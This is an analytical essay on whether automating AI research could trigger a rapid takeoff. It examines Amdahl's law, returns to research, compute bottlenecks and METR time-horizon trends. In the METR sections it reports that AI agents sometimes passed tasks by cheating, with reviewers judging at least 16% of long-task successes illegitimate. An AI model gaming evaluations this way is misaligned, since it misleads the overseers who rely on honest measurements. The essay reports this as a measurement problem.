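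People still choose most of the research questions. When an AI agent finishes a task in an hour, somebody has usually decided that the task was worth doing, described it and judged the result. We therefore know something about how well AI does research under human direction, but much less about how well it would do if it set its own direction for a year. It could do worse if small errors of judgement pile up, or better if human direction is what slows the work down. AI already has some part in setting direction, since Chan and colleagues report that it sometimes predicts more accurately than people which research ideas will succeed. But they also say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

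The need to check AI's work may limit the total speedup. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models work in which a fixed fraction of decisions needs human judgement, and in which specifying, checking and correcting all grow with the size of the task. Suppose that checking AI's work takes a person 5% of the time that doing the work would have taken. This has the same effect as capping k, the speedup on automated work, at 20. At 50% automation, even infinitely fast AI would then make the whole task 1.9 times faster instead of 2 times, a difference that would be hard to notice. At 99% automation, it would make the task 17 times faster instead of 100 times.

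Fast scenarios often avoid the bottleneck problem by the way they define their milestones. In the online discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one contributor reads the milestones of *AI 2027*, a rapid takeoff scenario, as referring to AI's weakest relevant ability. On this reading, a "superhuman coder" has to beat every research engineer at every engineering task, including whichever one would otherwise be the bottleneck. This makes the scenario consistent with Amdahl's law, but the disagreement is then entirely about when AI reaches the milestone.

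The remainder might also lie outside the AI companies. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even fully automating AI research wouldn't quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything, because most skills need practice on real problems and the companies have no record of how people close a funding round or run a negotiation. Programming is unusual because the text people leave behind is the work itself. Reed admits that this is partly a guess. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility. Their model separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and the narrow ones can accelerate alone. If Reed is right, f could reach 100% for AI research while remaining well below that for the larger process that takeoff requires.

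### Far outside the observed range

Even a perfect record of the partly automated period would cover only a small range in the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues note that the economic models behind most forecasts have a track record only for growth of a few percent a year. They also note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, and that full automation might produce the same increase in months or years.

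Estimates beyond that range vary enormously. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines an AI company with 200,000 copies of an AI as good as the best human researcher, each running at 50 times human speed. That is equivalent in raw labour to 10 million top researchers, thousands of times more than any company has. The essay compares this change to going from a much slower company to a normal one, and guesses that progress would be about 20 times as fast. The standard equation with Chan and colleagues' exponents gives a speed-up of almost 16,000 times for only a thousandfold increase. Both estimates extrapolate from companies with a few thousand researchers.

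More careful measurement at today's scale would narrow this gap but couldn't close it. One clean experiment with doubled staff would be enough if every doubling multiplied the speed of progress by the same amount. But Trammell's ceiling on useful parallel work implies that the benefit of each doubling can collapse beyond some point. He thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, and if so, history contains little evidence of the ceiling.

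The out-of-range argument has limits. Trammell points out that past data could still have ruled out an explosion. If algorithms had improved more slowly than the research effort behind them grew, the loop would fade on fixed inputs in both his model and the standard one. Those data may not cleanly separate better software from more computing power, however. Trammell also proposes widening the range by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. That would provide evidence about large groups of AI researchers, although a small problem presumably runs out of useful work for them sooner than a large one.

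### When the formula misleads

Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same while parts of it speed up. Research has no reason to do so.

In Jones's model, a laboratory moves the money it saves on automated tasks to the tasks that people still do. Suppose that machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive. Under Amdahl's law, research becomes 1.5 times as fast. But the laboratory can now spend its entire budget on the remaining tasks, which makes each of those 1.5 times as fast too, so progress is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast. The gap between the two results grows with automation. If infinitely productive AI also takes over a quarter of what people do now, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 2 and Jones's model gives 4. If it takes over nine-tenths, the speedups are 15 and 225.

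Spending more relieves a bottleneck only where money can buy more of what is scarce. An AI company can't hire ten times as many first-rate researchers or pay to shorten a training run whose steps have to happen in order. Substitution is probably more important. A laboratory that can run a thousand experiments for the old price of ten may not need to choose them so well, and may drop some work that was useful only because experiments were expensive. Either change makes a supposed bottleneck limit progress less than its old share of the time suggests.

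Other changes make progress slower than the formula predicts. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which each advance in automation reveals new kinds of work that only people can do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give a plausible example in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, where they expect human effort to shift towards checking that AI has designed and run its experiments correctly. A company might then automate 90% of its original tasks and find that its people are as busy as before.

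Cunningham and colleagues add the possibility of a "growth spurt". Suppose a model depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Perfecting that process doubles overall efficiency, and then the gains stop. Until then, the spurt may look exactly like the start of an explosion.

### A test that always lies ahead

If no present observation can count against a fast takeoff, a critic may reasonably ask whether the claim means anything. Toner and colleagues found that both sides at their workshop had this problem. When AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a limit on its general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the weakness would soon vanish. When AI automated more tasks, those who expected fast progress saw momentum, while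 those who expected slow progress thought AI would reach the next obstacle sooner.

The criticism is partly right. A claim about what follows full automation can be tested once full automation arrives, but its defenders can make it untestable by deciding afterwards what counts as full automation. For example, they could argue that the research can't really have been automated because progress hasn't exploded, and no evidence could prove them wrong. A definition that doesn't mention acceleration prevents this. Cotra's qualifies because it compares a company's progress with and without its technical staff, whatever the speed of that progress. If a company passed her test, its AI outperformed the best human researchers, and several years later AI was still only modestly better than people, the fast view would be wrong.

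Gradualists should also say what evidence would count against their view. The expanding pie is at least as hard to refute as an explosion, since another human task could always appear, and Reed's missing data could always be missing from one more field. Both sides could make predictions about the intermediate stages of automation. If AI does 90% of a fixed list of tasks at least ten times as fast, Amdahl's law implies an overall speedup of at least about 5.3 times. If a company reached 90% and went only twice as fast, either it had found new work for people or the formula was flawed, and both explanations would favour the gradual view.

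None of this makes an untested claim more probable. It means that, for now, confidence in either view has to come mostly from theory.

### What early speed-ups reveal

A better objection to the whole argument is that the loop can be measured while it is still weak. Cunningham and colleagues attempt this, and estimate that the loop has three-fifths of the strength it needs to sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has historically grown in proportion to research effort, so the loop can sustain itself only if those 7 points triple research effort in turn. To do that, each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Reports from engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents were launched,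 which means that tripling efficiency would not quite double research effort.

This figure is informative, because 1% would have made an imminent explosion much harder to believe and 30% would have been alarming. But it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and it could change. Under Amdahl's law, when AI does half the work ten times as fast as people, making it another 10% faster raises total speed by less than 1%. At full automation, the same improvement raises total speed by the full 10%. The feedback loop could therefore become about twelve times stronger as AI takes over the remaining work, with no change in how fast AI improves. A growth spurt would produce the opposite error, a high figure that later collapses. In a short summary for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't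 overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Crossing the threshold might also go unnoticed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When their ratio passes 1, small improvements start to amplify themselves, and this can happen while people are still involved. But the amplification starts from zero and builds smoothly. Suppose that the ratio is 1.1, that improvements take six months to feed back into research, and that without feedback a small lead would shrink by about two-thirds in a year. In Burtsev's equations, the lead would then take more than ten years to double. Hiring and extra chips can also produce very rapid progress while the ratio is below 1. The speed of progress alone therefore can't show whether a self-amplifying loop exists.

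### Versions already in trouble

Some versions of both views make definite claims about the partly automated period, and these are already losing ground.

Partial automation most weakens the fast-takeoff idea that AI contributes nothing to AI research until it crosses a threshold. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. Yudkowsky's guess that AI would go from mediocre to great at improving itself within about a month also looks less plausible than it did in 2021. If the systems of 2025 counted as mediocre, the predicted month ended long ago. Anyone who keeps the guess has to say that those systems didn't count as mediocre, and should say which future system would.

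On the gradual side, the evidence counts against the claim that AI can't speed up AI research at all, though less decisively, because more code doesn't always mean more progress and staff may overestimate their productivity gains. It also counts against any version of the gradual view in which AI stays limited to well-defined engineering tasks, because AI sometimes judges research ideas better than experts do.

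Sceptics who expect only a modest speed-up from full automation are harder to refute, because they would also predict a total speed of 1.3 at 26% automation. The same is true of believers in a fast takeoff who expect AI's share of the work to climb smoothly to 95% before anything dramatic happens. Even at 95%, Amdahl's law limits total speed to 20, and a gradualist who expects people to keep doing the last 5% of the work for a decade would have predicted the same climb.

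## What past data say about returns to research and the need for compute

Researchers can estimate r, the returns to research effort, from past data by dividing the number of times software quality doubled over some period by the number of times research input doubled over the same period.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research input by counting the papers published in each field, and took the growth of software quality from existing estimates of training efficiency. By this measure, software is three times as good if this year's methods match last year's results with a third of the computing. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

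Chan and colleagues, who based their 17-month calculation on these estimates, also give 90% intervals of 1.069 to 3.212 for language models and 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708 for the other two fields. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, each interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The last two intervals include values below and above 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with either a slowing or an accelerating feedback loop. With β = 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, five doublings of software quality would take more than five years at the low end of the last interval (r = 0.380) and about six and a half months at the high end (r = 2.708).

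The intervals are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each field. They couldn't see whether progress slowed as ideas ran out, so they had to assume it was steady. Computer chess has better records, because programs have had ratings for decades, but chess programs aren't the kind of AI that people expect to start an intelligence explosion.

Counting papers also misses research that spills over from other fields. Modern language models, for example, use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a wider count would show research input growing more slowly, which would raise r. On the output side, the estimates cover only training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether the returns are similar for the efficiency of running a model.

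The interval for language models lies wholly above 1, and language models are the field that matters most here. But Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure of research input, using OpenAI's staff and its compute, meaning computing power. From late 2022 to 2025 the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled each year. They gave compute a weight of about two-thirds, based on its share of OpenAI's research spending. In continuous growth rates, that gives

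r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The field with the highest estimate under one measure of input therefore falls just below the threshold under another.

### More researchers on the same chips

Even 0.96 is too high for a software-only loop, because it describes a period in which staff and compute both grew. After full automation on a fixed stock of chips, only research labour would grow. In the simplest formula, research input equals compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3). Doubling labour alone then raises research input by 26%, and r for labour alone is a third of r for both together. Ho and Whitfill note that this correction puts all their estimates below 1. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and the top of the language-model interval drops to 1.07.

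This formula assumes a particular answer to the question of how well researchers can replace compute. A more general one leaves the answer open:

research input = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use 2% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing their experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and most extra ideas can't be tested until compute is available. At σ = 0, research needs both in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. The simpler formula is the case where σ = 1.

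If σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can raise research input only up to a ceiling. With equal starting weights on labour and compute, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

| σ | Largest possible increase in research input from labour alone |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |

The fourth row matches an example in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold, enough to fit a year of progress into about 12 days. So a shortage of compute rules out endless acceleration whenever σ is below 1, but it rules out a fast takeoff only if σ is well below 1.

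### One data set, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From the size of that response, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

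They then changed one assumption. Researchers may have to test an idea at close to the size of a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time, to find out whether it will improve that model, and frontier models keep growing. In the second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which depends on the ratio of its research compute to its training compute. Computing operations became cheaper over the decade, but near-frontier experiments became more expensive, and their price rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

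If σ is above 1, the loop runs away when r is above 1, as in the standard model. If σ is below 1, the loop runs away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible, because it would mean that even a fixed human staff could produce an explosion. A σ near zero would favour the version of the gradual view in which the loop cannot run away until machines can make chips. A σ above 1 is compatible with both views.

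Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their two estimates. The second has a statistical argument in its favour, because adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer enormously, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. But its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second estimate, this ratio determines the number of experiments, so the calculation assumes that the number never changed. That is a poor basis for estimating how companies trade experiments against researchers, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

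The first estimate is also uncertain. When they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, although this one falls on the other side of 1. The difference from 1 is within the margin of error, and at 0.89 the ceiling would still be several hundredfold, so this result gives little support to the case for a tight bottleneck. But it shows how much the answer depends on guesses about the price of compute.

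Chan and colleagues point out that better software might also relieve the shortage of compute by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Both inputs grow together, so the loop again needs only r above 1, whatever σ is. But this doesn't work if experiments have to be close to frontier scale, because the company would use the same efficiency gain to build a better frontier model, and a test at that scale would take as many chips as before.

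Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can rely on tests at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many. A one-off gain like this wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion, but if AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests, the number of useful experiments that could be run on the same chips would keep growing. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. Nobody knows how far AI could extend this, and we can't really find out from data on human researchers.

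### Inputs that rose together

Better records of the same decade might not show how much of the improvement in software came from labour and how much from compute, because all three grew at once. Suppose that a company's staff doubles every year, its compute quadruples, and its software becomes three times as good. If the improvement came entirely from the added researchers, doubling the staff on fixed chips would still triple software quality. If it came entirely from the added compute, doubling the staff would do nothing. Both explanations fit every year of the record perfectly, as does any mixture of the two, and twenty more years of the same growth wouldn't help distinguish them.

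The invented figures are close to the real ones. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold. Chan and colleagues accept that this joint growth probably biases estimates of r upward, because some of the progress credited to research may have needed the extra compute.

Estimates also differ on how much of the recent acceleration in research is due to AI and how much to compute. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to below 50%. The calculation uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If Ho and Whitfill had given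 labour an exponent of 0.55 instead of a third, their corrected central estimates would run from 0.66 to 1.05, again falling on both sides of the threshold.

### Gains that appear only at scale

One way to separate the effects of research and compute is to rebuild old software and test it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier statistical study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed its modern features to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called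 the LSTM, improved it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The total was still below 100 after adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested.

Most of the missing gains seem to depend on scale. In training runs at several model sizes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating that trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Counted in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers and the better rule, account for 88% of that total.

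A single invention can look like years of steady progress if its benefit grows with compute and compute grows every year, which complicates estimates of r. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of ever-larger modern transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over a plainer transformer stays at a factor of two. The numerator of r can therefore be large or zero depending on which old model serves as the baseline.

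The 352-fold figure relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The work also stops at 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. Progress could continue even if a company's stock of chips stopped growing. If that stock were enormous, the company would keep the full benefit of the transformer at that scale, and its AI researchers could still discover something equally good.

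Researchers might struggle to recognise an invention that helps only at scale, because in a small test it can appear to help only a little, or even do harm. They would need experiments near the frontier to find such inventions, so the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's second estimate seems about right in these cases.

### Anthropic's smaller training runs

Newer evidence points the other way. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to figures that outsiders have to estimate. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. According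 to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the largest Claude models may well have used more. Still, Kaplan's statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that better algorithms help only when training runs keep growing.

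It is much weaker evidence that researchers could have found those algorithms without more compute. Training the released model is only one use of a company's chips. You reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that presumably went to serving customers, but the budget for experiments probably grew a lot too. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If finding good algorithms takes a great many experiments, one would expect small training runs and a large experimental budget.

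Anthropic's records could be more useful than its statement. If training runs stayed modest while research compute grew sharply, the ratio between them, which Whitfill and Wu had to hold constant, has changed, and Anthropic's yearly figures would allow a much better estimate of σ. Chan, Padarath and colleagues say companies could fairly easily track headcount, how they divide compute between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to compute.

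Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress is better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public data sets of each year. At their largest scale, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer models 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, they amount to about 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold a year that Ho and Whitfill assumed. Using the lower rate in the OpenAI calculation would reduce r from 0.96 to about 0.55. The runs were small and the benchmarks easy, so the rate at the frontier may well be higher.

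Ho and Whitfill say that an explosion would look less likely if most software improvement came from data, though AI can also filter data, check it and invent new training problems. AI should do this best in AI research, where a program can try a change and quickly measure the result. Chan and colleagues expect AI to depend more on slow and costly feedback from the physical world in fields such as biology.

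### The distance to a self-sustaining loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today's loop has about three-fifths of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, and uncertainty about r affects this estimate too. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI alone can keep speeding up AI progress, with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. The definition therefore assumes a fixed stock of chips, which the leading companies have not had in any recent year. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that AI has not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

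The three-fifths figure assumes that software efficiency has grown in proportion to research effort, which means an r of roughly 1. For other values of r, a rough correction is to multiply the figure by r. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, the loop would have between 0.7 and 1.1 times the strength it needs, so it might already have passed the threshold. Their correction for fixed compute would lower that range to between 0.24 and 0.38.

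The loop should strengthen as AI takes over more of the work, but in the standard model its strength at full automation equals r. If the corrected estimates are right, software alone could not sustain the acceleration even at full automation.

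## Shortening doubling times in task length

If AI were already speeding up its own development, the abilities of AI systems should be growing at an increasing rate. Checking for this doesn't require estimating r or separating researchers' contribution from that of chips. The best-known record is METR's tracking of AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR first found that horizons doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled every three to four months. The speed-up is probably real, but it began before AI did much AI research.

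### From human times to a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to complete software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. AI agents attempt every task six times with the same instructions, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating.

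METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. People typically made about four attempts at each. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

METR then fits a curve for each AI system:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the AI completes a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable AI has a higher α, while β (not the β in the growth equation) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If α is 4.14 and β is 0.6, the AI has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, so its 50% time horizon is two hours. It has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task. METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same curve, so that horizon isn't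 an independent check on the 50% figure.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are closer to those of a freelancer new to the project than to those of somebody who has worked on it for years.

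### From seven months to four

METR's original paper, published in March 2025, covered systems going back to 2019. A seven-month doubling time means horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year. By August 2025 growth had sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days for the newer trend, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. Fits limited to systems released in 2025 give about three months. Horizons that double every three months grow 16-fold a year, compared with eightfold for those that double every four months.

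Estimates for single systems are much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally. Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5, so the central estimates imply a doubling every two and a half months. The low end of the Opus interval implies a doubling every five months, and the high end implies one every five weeks. Cotra had predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low.

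In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described the task suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best systems pass so many tasks that few remain to tell them apart.

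METR's update of 20 November 2026 tries to fix this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and introduce a new index, MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI does worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

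This matters for takeoff because choosing a research direction is more like designing a good test than fixing a program. A steep trend in coding could continue for some time and still provide little evidence about the abilities AI would need to direct its own research.

### Did other measures speed up too?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared METR's horizon with three other measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch took the logarithm of METR's horizons, so that a steady doubling time appears as a straight line. It then fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

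A flexible curve can nearly always fit old data, so Epoch tested each curve on data that hadn't been used to fit it. Epoch fitted the curve to the earlier systems, checked the curve's predictions over the following six months, then added another system and repeated the process.

Progress since 2023 had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictions overall came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several continuously accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a growth rate.

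WeirdML showed no speed-up. It allows an AI only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in recent training. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of systems from before reasoning models, so Epoch might have missed a change. The three measures that did show a speed-up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies train hard on these skills, so the three results are not independent evidence of a general acceleration.

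A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index became 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. These dates are probably too rough to be evidence against reasoning models as the cause, even though OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, five months after the earlier date. If a trend jumps and then continues more steeply, a fit made of two connected lines will tend to put the bend before the jump.

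In Epoch's published scores, progress was fastest around the arrival of reasoning models, then slowed to a rate still more than twice the earlier one. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 132.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, a rate of between 5 and 6 points a year. It then rose to 142.3 with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, at about 18 points a year, and to 154.0 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, at about 13. A feedback loop strengthening over this period should have made the last stretch the fastest, although the scores are uncertain by several points and there are only three stretches to compare.

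### Explanations for the 2024 change

The date is a serious problem for the feedback explanation. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic was still in the low single digits in January 2025. Even if AI had done 5% of the research in 2024 instantly, the total speed-up under Amdahl's law would have been about 5%, far below 40% or 90%. AI may have helped in ways that don't show up as a share of code, but that help would have had to be enormous to produce either speed-up.

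Reinforcement learning fits the date of the speedup much better, because companies began using far more of it then to train reasoning models, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The speedup could be temporary. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning and raises the amount tenfold each year. After two years it would be spending as much on reinforcement learning as its entire original training budget, and from then on that amount could grow only about as fast as the budget itself. If this explanation is right, doubling times should lengthen again in 2026 or 2027.

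There is little sign of a slowdown so far, as METR's November update still describes rapid improvement. But a nearly saturated benchmark is bad at detecting either a slowdown or a speed-up. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that bigger reinforcement learning runs would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours. The new training method sped up progress without producing the very large jump that some people expected.

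Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if progress sped up because AI became easier to improve, and not because AI supplied more research labour, then each unit of research effort produced more progress than people had thought. That raises estimates of the returns to research, and so the chance of an intelligence explosion later. People who attribute less of the speed-up to AI labour should therefore attribute more of it to high returns, so they can't simply dismiss it. This is right, but a burst of high returns from one new training method may not last until full automation.

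More compute explains less of the 2024 change. The leading companies' compute was already growing several-fold a year, and steady growth in an input doesn't by itself change the trend. But the compute used to answer each question did rise at the right time, because reasoning models use much more of it. Epoch lists this among several changes that happened within a few months of each other, and its curves can't separate their effects.

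METR's trend might have steepened because of the tasks used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the best systems passed through this range between 2023 and 2025, when the trend steepened.

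This may well have exaggerated the speed-up, but two facts suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. Time horizons didn't start growing more slowly after they passed 30 minutes, and growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't use human completion times, also sped up.

Errors in the human times threaten the trend less than one might expect. If METR overestimates every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different treatments of uncertain times and failed human attempts. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR's best people attempted the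 hardest tasks, METR would underestimate the length of those tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### Long tasks and cheating

A shortage of long tasks makes horizons from 2025 onward unreliable, but it can't explain a change that began when horizons were still minutes long. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that 66 of the 170 tasks in METR's original suite took people at most 30 seconds, and only seven came from the set of AI research tasks lasting at least eight hours. *How to game the METR plot* adds that just 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025. One or two extra successes in that range could noticeably raise a system's horizon, and a company could get them by training on similar problems.

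Cheating has the same limitation as an explanation for the 2024 speedup. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. If nobody had caught them, an AI that seemed to pass half of its long tasks would really have passed 42%. With a β of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the corrected horizon would be about 31% shorter, which is roughly half a doubling, or two months of progress at the recent rate. An error of that size is worrying for a single system, and would bias the trend if cheating kept becoming more common, but it can't turn a seven-month doubling time into a four-month one over several years.

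### The stronger candidate in 2026

Feedback is a more plausible explanation for any speedup in 2026, because by then AI was doing a real share of the work. Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two, according to Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considered four explanations for this jump: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that carry over to longer tasks, and more productive researchers.

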